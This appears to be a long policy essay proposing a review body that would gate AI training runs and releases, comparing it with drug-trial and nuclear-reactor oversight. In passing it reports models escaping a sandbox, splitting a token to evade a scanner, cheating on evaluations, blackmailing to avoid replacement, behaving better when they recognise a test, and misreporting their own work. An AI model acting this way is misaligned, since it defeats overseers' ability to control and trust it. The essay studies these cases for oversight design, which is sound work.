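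OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of outside assessment as confirming or adding evidence to claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. The tester therefore helps the developer decide, much as a data monitoring committee helps a sponsor, but often with less information. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, the models' raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire.

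The contract also limited what METR could publish. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that the evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. Readers of such a report can't know whether a missing criticism was never written or was removed during approval.

The other weakness is timing. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company while staff are still training or testing it, and outsiders who arrive just before release miss that period.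 By then the developer has probably also announced a launch to its customers, so a bad result is more expensive to act on.

Reviews of Anthropic's models have gone deeper but come no sooner. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. A warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger grows, but a finding that comes nearly four months later can at best influence the next model.

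### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access". By early December both companies had signed agreements with quite different terms.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it expects evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend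 on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees probably matter little to the firm as a whole, but they may matter a great deal to the partners who manage the account.

METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

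OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The published terms for three of the arrangements differ most in who controls what the assessor sees.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
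| Task | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Agreed models, claims and periods, over four months | A few models, selected tests and past records, over six weeks |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorized; Apollo may suggest names | Not set out in Transluce's summary of terms |
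| Publication | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

METR's assignment at OpenAI is broader than the other three. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, which is a fair description.

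Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce was due to start in early December. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. Many official regulators could usefully copy this rule, because a refusal to show a document is itself evidence.

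Critics mainly object to the limits on Apollo's contact with employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted in the article that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

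OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It has also just suffered a serious security failure, so it has reason to be careful about whom it gives passwords to. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they don't explain why Altman had promised more two months earlier, or why Anthropic could offer much more a month before.

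*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three staff members in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell evaluators something unwelcome. People who talk to evaluators need written protection, issued by someone other than their employer.

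Anthropic has compared its approach to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the access involved, but a bank inspector reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings. Transluce's agreement comes closest to giving an outside reviewer a route to someone with binding power. Transluce's full, unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions there. The directors on that committee can reverse the chief executive's decisions, so they could act on a finding that the public never sees.

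### What the law requires

None of the main American and European rules makes training or release wait for anyone's approval.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; notify the European Commission of the most powerful models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state | Since January 2026 |
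| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly similar, with independent audits | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer, and require it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also send the Commission a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they release the model. The Commission reads the report while customers are already using the model, so its role is closer to an NRC inspector's than to that of the Canadian official who signs the consents at Darlington.

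The state laws depend mostly on publication. A developer that breaks its own published framework may face penalties, but it wrote the framework and can revise it. Under SB 53, a developer must also send California regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are useful because they cover models before release, but the state only receives them and doesn't approve anything. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

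OpenAI endorsed two California bills on AI review in September 2026. It says SB 813 deals with the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 with standards for AI auditors. Better auditors would help, but a developer can release a model before a well-qualified auditor has finished assessing it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing the embedded assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A signatory that ignored the accord would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would face no penalty.

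Governments can still act after something goes wrong. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case may make AI developers more careful, as lawsuits over dangerous drugs have done for drug companies. But a court can't undo an injury, so drug regulators don't rely on lawsuits alone.

China is the main exception. Companies there must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The process mostly governs what content a service may produce, including on political subjects, and does not cover training. It shows that a government can make AI companies wait for official permission, but not that officials would look for the right dangers.

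In the United States, even most proposals for stronger rules would not require developers to get a regulator's approval before proceeding. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released. CAISI would recommend safeguards but have no power "to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, whereas a Canadian reactor operator would have to wait for the regulator. A government could therefore speed up releases by leaving posts at CAISI unfilled.

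## What an AI gating body would review and how it would decide

A gating body for AI would first need a list of steps to review. The steps are doses in a drug trial and power levels in a reactor startup, but an AI model can become more dangerous in several ways, some without further training. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals for governing AI but left out the question of when to act, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures.

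### Five kinds of step

| Step | What changes | What the developer can measure before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | The computing power spent on the model's basic training | The finished model, in isolation |
| A new round of reinforcement learning | The model's skill and persistence at tasks | Smaller runs beforehand; versions saved during the run |
| Internal use | Employees give the model real work | Records of what it did on that work |
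| Wider permission to act | Access to the internet or to passwords; longer work without supervision | Each use of the new permission, and each action the controls blocked |
| Public release | Anyone can use the model | Misuse and failures, but only after the public is exposed |

Reinforcement learning suits staged review best, because a smaller run can supply the evidence for a larger one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold in August while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. The smaller runs served the same purpose as an earlier cohort in a clinical trial.

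But training has no natural stopping places, so the body would have to create them. A trial protocol limits the jump from one dose to the next, and a similar limit could apply to computing power. If no run could use more than three times the computing power of the last reviewed run, a developer would need four intermediate runs, each with a review, before one 100 times as large. The factor of three is arbitrary, and somebody would have to revise it as training methods improve, since a better method can make a model more capable without extra computing power.

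Granting a model new permissions is the easiest step to overlook. A training run can take weeks, but an engineer can give a model internet access in minutes. Although the model itself is the same afterwards, it can now affect people outside the company, so granting access should count as a step.

A developer that releases a model to the public but runs it on its own computers can withdraw it later. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people have copies and the release can't be undone, so the review before publication is the last one whose decision can be enforced.

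According to Narayanan and colleagues, OpenAI's approach in 2023 governed decisions about deployment rather than earlier decisions about training. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 take place between the research, internal use and release stages, so a much larger reinforcement learning run would not trigger a review while it stays within research. This gap matters more now because risks are emerging earlier, during development, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

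### The data package

The package should contain capability tests, safeguard tests, incident records and a forecast that the developer wrote before the step.

Capability tests check whether a model can do dangerous things. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, gives examples such as helping someone develop biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. The package should therefore record which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how much time the testers spent, and whether they used a version that rarely refuses. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received OpenAI's setup guide for its coding tools. Sharing such a guide makes outsiders less likely to underestimate a model because they set it up badly.

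Even careful testers can't find everything that millions of users will. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework, argues that developers must assume other people can get more out of a model than the testers did, and set their thresholds to allow for that. Suppose the last model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks at release and 52 percent three months later, after users had built better tools for it. If the body would tolerate at most 60 percent in public hands, it should require the next model to score no higher than 48 percent at release, which leaves room for another 12-point gain.

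Safeguard tests are attempts to break the controls. In OpenAI's version, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents that the controls should keep separate. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company also reran a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI published no counts.

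Reviewers would need to know how many failures staff replayed to test a monitor and how many it caught. If a monitor catches all of 30 replayed failures, its true miss rate could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To bring that figure down to one in 100, staff would have to replay about 300 failures, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

Incident records cover what went wrong in training, testing and internal use, including the actions that controls blocked. They are of little use without a statement of how much activity was monitored. Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its leading reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The body should treat an empty incident log from an unmonitored run as missing data, as a trial committee would treat a volunteer's lost blood results.

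Much of this material already exists. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its outside assessors can receive saved versions of models, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

### The forecast

Before each step, the developer should write down the test scores and incident rate it expects, each as a range. This is modeled on reactor startups, where NRC inspectors check that results at a power plateau have been compared with predictions.

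Suppose the limit on the hacking tasks is 48 percent, the developer forecasts 30 to 36 percent, and the new model solves 45 percent. A body that checked only the limit would let the next step go ahead. Under the reactor rule, the developer would first have to explain why the score was nine points above the forecast range. The test answers may have leaked into the training data, in which case the score is inflated and the test needs replacing. Or the training may have improved a skill that nobody was trying to improve, and the next run could do so again.

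Developers can forecast overall performance fairly well in some cases. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less, while other abilities remained hard to predict. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 162 minutes, which was on trend. That is one successful case, and the uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes was wide enough that the result was also consistent with a sizeable departure from the trend.

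A model's behaviour is harder to predict than its scores. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they run in. In 2026, a model built for long tasks kept trying to get past them. Staff had told it to post a result only to the company's Slack, but the task's own instructions required a submission to the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, then posted the result to GitHub. OpenAI found that its existing tests had not caught this kind of failure.

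Even poor forecasts are useful, because the body can respond to them by approving smaller steps. A developer whose last three forecasts were wrong should get a smaller increase in computing power than one whose forecasts were accurate.

Developers could avoid surprises by writing very wide ranges. If each range is meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, about one forecast in five should miss. A developer with honest ranges would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting all 20 of 20 independent forecasts right, so a perfect record would be a reason for the gating body to ask for narrower ranges.

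### Safety cases for training

Someone then has to argue from these results that the next step is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines a safety case in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Such a case is harder to make for a training run, because the run will determine the model's abilities, whereas an aircraft manufacturer makes its case for an aircraft that already exists. A safety case for training therefore depends on a forecast of those abilities and is weak if the forecast is poor.

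OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

The guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a test, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because grading that reasoning could teach the model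 to disguise it.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the rules for people. Staff must write dissents that imagine how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run. The company must be able to pause it and return to an earlier version. Naming the approvers improves on the published HORNBILL protocol, which leaves it unclear who has the final say, but all three work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also proposes counting a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a control stops it. The gating body should adopt this rule, because a blocked attempt can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

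The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and release would need separate safety cases. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) offers a structure that covers more stages, focused on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Under this structure, the developer must be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it.

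One event could refute the claim about internal use. OpenAI's long-task model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from a test server, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later. Its written reasoning included the goal of getting around the scanner. On a strict reading, OpenAI could not have made Apollo's claim about that model.

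Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases. He describes a system in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that the company never released. Holds before training runs would partly address these objections because they would pause development earlier, and the body could include security against theft in the package.

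His other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgment under heavy commercial pressure, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. He would rather start with blunt limits, such as a cap on computing power for AI research or a six-month wait before developers may use new models for that research.

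A body that relied only on safety cases would probably fail in the way Westover describes, but a reviewing body can work alongside his limits. A cap on computing power sets the largest step anyone may take, and the body decides whether a developer may take a step within that cap.

### Decision rules

Today's thresholds are mostly descriptions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI's "High" level for AI that speeds up AI research is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The framework does not describe the tests in detail. No test score corresponds directly to that description, so people have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

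A numerical threshold is harder to argue away in a meeting than structured judgment, but it goes out of date, and a developer can train towards it. In structured judgment, reviewers answer the same written questions at every step. Each member writes an answer before the discussion so that a confident chair doesn't settle the matter early. Reviewers using this method can consider things that nobody anticipated when setting a threshold.

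The body should use both fixed thresholds and its members' judgment. A result over a threshold should force a hold, whatever the members think. A result under it should only allow the members to start judging whether to authorize the next step. HORNBILL's committee likewise applies a limit set by the statistical model, then uses its own judgment.

| Results | Decision |
|---|---|
| All under their thresholds and within forecast, and the members find the safety case convincing | Consent to the named step, for a limited time |
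| One over its threshold | Hold |
| One under its threshold but outside its forecast | Hold until the developer has tested an explanation |
| One inconclusive | Hold; the developer may repeat the test or propose a smaller step |

A result is inconclusive if its margin of error includes the threshold, if the test lacked hard enough questions, or if the model identified the test as a test in too many runs. In each case the default is to wait, but Westover himself warns that a pause could last too long, delaying AI's benefits or letting an adversary build powerful systems first. The body should therefore have to reply within a fixed time, either consenting or naming the evidence it would need to consent. If it missed the deadline, the hold would continue and the delay would go on its public record.

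The body should compare each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, according to the *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Comparing it with the previous model worked because the change was large enough to notice. But if each of ten successive models misbehaved 10 percent more often than the one before, none would look much worse than its predecessor, yet the last would misbehave 2.6 times as often as the original model.

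### Example: one model, three answers

METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and estimates its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a person would need to complete it, not how long the model runs.

In June 2026 METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

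Suppose a gating body had set a 24-hour limit for the next round of reinforcement learning and compared that limit with METR's central estimate.

| How the scorer treats cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Go on to judgment |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hold |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Hold |

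The model and its attempts are the same in every row. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, so it might hardly count as a step. At 270 hours, it could do nearly seven weeks of a person's full-time work. If the members chose the scoring rule after seeing this table, they would in effect be voting on the step. The developer could defend counting cheats as failures because the model didn't do the task. A sceptic could answer that finding hidden source code is itself a dangerous skill. Both arguments have some merit, so the body must fix the rule before anyone runs the test, just as a trial's sponsor and committee fix the limits for stopping early in advance.

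METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly gets a lower time horizon and looks safer. The body should pair this rule with a limit on cheating, above which the whole measurement counts as inconclusive. The testers would then close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks with clearer instructions, because METR thinks prompts and wording also influence how often a model cheats.

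The body also has to decide in advance which part of the interval to compare with the limit. If it used the upper end, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail under every scoring rule, because even the interval around its lowest estimate extends to 40 hours. This is the cautious choice, similar to the European Medicines Agency's use of the highest exposure in any one volunteer. With an interval as wide as the first one, a model would need an estimate below about 7 hours to pass a 24-hour limit. Developers would object, but they could narrow the interval by paying for more test tasks.

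METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, likewise rated the model below "High" for AI self-improvement. Both judgments may well be right, but a gating body in this position should withhold approval for the next step, because the scores came from the developer and the trend predicts this model only if it resembles earlier ones, which the failed measurement should have checked.

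### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model can behave better when it knows it is being watched. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it called the situation a test. If it had recognised the test in 80 percent of runs, the average blackmail rate would have been about 16 percent, which would badly understate the risk in real use. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

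The problem persists in newer models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A falling incident rate should therefore not be enough for a gating body to give consent.

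To limit the effect of models recognising tests, the body can require the developer to report how often the model recognised each one and to exclude those runs from any claim of good behaviour. It can give more weight to records of ordinary internal work, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested. It can also refuse consent if training has made the model's reasoning harder to read. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Reviewers should ask how often each of those models recognised the tests before relying on that comparison.

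None of this would catch a model that hid its misconduct perfectly, so the controls on a model should be designed without assuming that it passed its tests honestly.

### Tests that become too easy

Developers release models faster than researchers can write hard tests. The 270-hour reading for GPT-5.6 Sol was far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. If a blood test result is above the highest calibrated value, the laboratory can dilute the sample and repeat the test, but testers of AI models have to write longer tasks.

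Timing one skilled person on each of 50 new 270-hour tasks would take 13,500 hours, or nearly seven years of one person's work. With 50 people it would still take almost seven weeks. This costs little compared with a large training run, but the delay is not small, so the work has to start before the developer needs the results. The gating body could refuse to accept as evidence for the next step any test on which the current model already scores above, say, 80 percent. The developer would then have a reason to pay for a replacement early.

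### No agreed toxic dose

In cancer trials, a dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to limit further dose increases. AI has no agreed equivalent. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers are disasters, so nobody can run a trial that waits for one to happen.

The body would have to base its stopping rules on smaller events that might come before a disaster, and its choice of events would be partly arbitrary. Medical grading is partly arbitrary too, since a committee of doctors had to decide what separates a severe headache from a moderate one. A first version could stop a run after one unauthorized entry into an outside system, or after two attempts, successful or not, to evade a control. If the rules proved too strict, the body could loosen them after publishing its reasons.

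Who grades the events matters as much as which events are on the list. When OpenAI replayed old situations, it judged every action its new monitoring missed to be of low severity. In one, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments for no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but a timeout prevented this. An outside reviewer might grade either action higher, so somebody who didn't run the test should grade them again, as with the moderate headache in the invented drug trial.

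### Harm that appears after the review

Reviewers can't find a harm that appears only in use. OpenAI learned of the sandbox escape and the split token after it began limited internal use of the model. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that a fixed set of tests can't cover every behaviour.

An AI gating body has reason to set more hold points and authorize a smaller step at each. It could consent to use by 200 employees for a month, then review the incident records before extending consent to 2,000. Each consent should also name the events that cancel it, such as a new permission for the system or an incident above a set severity grade.

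Stopping rules have to catch problems that arise between reviews. Under the system OpenAI described in August 2026, monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour, which is how long the earlier model needed to find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's September guidelines go further and recommend pausing the affected run automatically. At a hold, the developer should have to show that the automatic pause works by triggering it on a live run without warning the staff on duty.

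## Who would appoint, pay and overrule an AI gating body

A gating body with good tests and clear rules may still give way the first time a developer disagrees with it. Whether it does depends largely on who appoints, pays and can overrule its members. Drug trials and reactors offer three models: a committee of the company's own staff, a panel of outside experts whom the company pays, and a public authority whose consent the company needs.

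In a hypothetical case, an AI model scores under the limit on a set of hacking tasks, but nine points above its developer's forecast range. The reviewers want an explanation before the next round of reinforcement learning. The chief executive wants to start that round on Friday because a rival is about to release a new model.

### A committee of the developer's own staff

A developer that copied the plant operations review committee would appoint senior staff from research, security and safety. They could meet at short notice and easily consult the people who ran the tests, but the chief executive could overrule a vote to delay the next step.

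At Constellation's nuclear plants, the committee would then have had 24 hours to notify more senior people outside the plant. Only the board ranks above a chief executive, so an AI developer's committee should notify the board and someone outside the company, such as an embedded evaluator or a government agency. The training run should then wait three working days, because staff can start it before directors have read the notice.

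The directors could reverse the chief executive's decision, as the safety committee of OpenAI's board can. If they uphold it, the run starts the following week. The outside recipient knows about the reviewers' objection and can ask questions, but the objection has delayed the run by only a few days.

Developers could do all this without a new law, and some are building parts of it. On 3 December 2026 the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

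A duty to report disagreement has no effect if members avoid disagreeing. They have reason to, since they work for the chief executive and many would own shares in the company. If they vote for "yes, with extra monitoring", no notice goes out. The duty should therefore apply to each member. If members write down their answers before the discussion, any answer that favours waiting should be reported outside the company, even if its writer lost the vote.

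### A panel of outside experts

A data monitoring committee for AI might consist of five outsiders whom the developer appoints and pays. If they reviewed the results and recommended waiting, the developer could still start the training run.

A drug company can overrule its committee too, but it needs FDA's approval to sell the drug, and FDA can stop the trial in the meantime. American AI developers need no such approval, so a developer that overrules its panel risks only the consequences of members resigning or speaking publicly.

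The panel would also lack the advantage a data monitoring committee has in a blinded trial, where the committee sees a comparison that the sponsor can't. An AI developer sees every result before its panel does, and may decide which ones to share.

An AI panel has less reason than a trial committee to keep its advice secret. Trial committees keep early results secret to protect the trial, but a model's test scores don't change when the public hears that the panel advised against the next run. The panel could publish its advice the same day, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the developer went ahead anyway, its customers and employees would know, so the right to publish is probably the panel's most useful power short of a veto.

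### A public authority

If the developer needs a regulator's consent to start the run, the regulator's staff ask for the same explanation when it applies, and the run doesn't start on Friday. The developer can explain the score, propose a smaller run or go to court. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

The developer can also ask a senator to intervene. Developers have reason to pressure reviewers who can stop a training run, and the people who appoint them, as the dismissal of Canada's chief nuclear regulator showed. The design that gives reviewers the most power therefore needs to protect them most strongly from this pressure.

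A country can combine several designs. A nuclear plant's own committee, its company's offsite board and the regulator all review the same reactor. For AI, an internal committee could review every step, an outside panel the larger ones, and a regulator only the few largest.

### Approval before training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in regulatory approval. Developers would at first notify the government of their largest training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting. The rules for release would be phased in similarly. Developers would share their safety tests, independent testers would add their own, and eventually regulators would decide whether to authorize the model. If regulators weren't satisfied, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

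Unlike a large power reactor, a training run could be hidden in a rented data centre, so the regulator needs a way to check that a run hasn't started. Belfield describes one proposal in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a run that nobody reported. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could also visit data centres to look for tampering. Governments would let developers build up large stocks of advanced chips only if the developers accepted this oversight.

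Belfield expected only a few companies to make such runs, each once or twice a year, which a small regulator could handle. But OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra, and developers also make large reinforcement learning runs between releases. A regulator would now face many more requests unless it reviewed only the largest runs.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes licensing AI training by computing power, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. Under the scheme in the *Appendixes* to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, companies in the United States would register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. Nobody could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP without an international agreement.

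A national authority would also have to approve a developer's safety plan before the developer trained a model strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. This requirement is flawed because nobody knows whether a model is strong in all three until its training ends. The limits on computing power avoid this problem because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it begins.

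Aguirre would also build the hold into the machines. Any cluster of linked chips capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. At that speed, a cluster would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the governor would have many chances to stop the run. The chips would presumably stop if permission did not arrive, which is closer to a reactor's hold point than anything else in these proposals. But anyone who captured or hacked the governor could switch off a country's AI industry.

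Another idea is to embed government inspectors in the training run. They would have a fixed share of its computing power for their own tests, and could pause it whenever the model seemed to be becoming too capable for its safeguards. The developer could appeal for permission to continue. In the invented case, the run might start on Friday and the inspectors might pause it the following Wednesday.

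Inspectors would catch problems that a review before the run can't, but they would have to act when a pause costs the developer most. The rules should let a single inspector pause a run for two days and let only a panel extend the pause.

### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards.

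In return, a certified developer would get protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when users misuse its models to harm others. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

In the invented case, the private body could threaten to withdraw the certificate, but if the protection it provides is worth $100 million to the developer and starting the run on Friday is worth $300 million, the developer will start anyway. The developer might also find a more lenient body.

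Under Ball's proposal, the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body certified then loses protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, because a disaster at another developer it certified could end their own protection. The penalty is so broad that a commission may hesitate to use it, particularly if one body has certified most of the industry.

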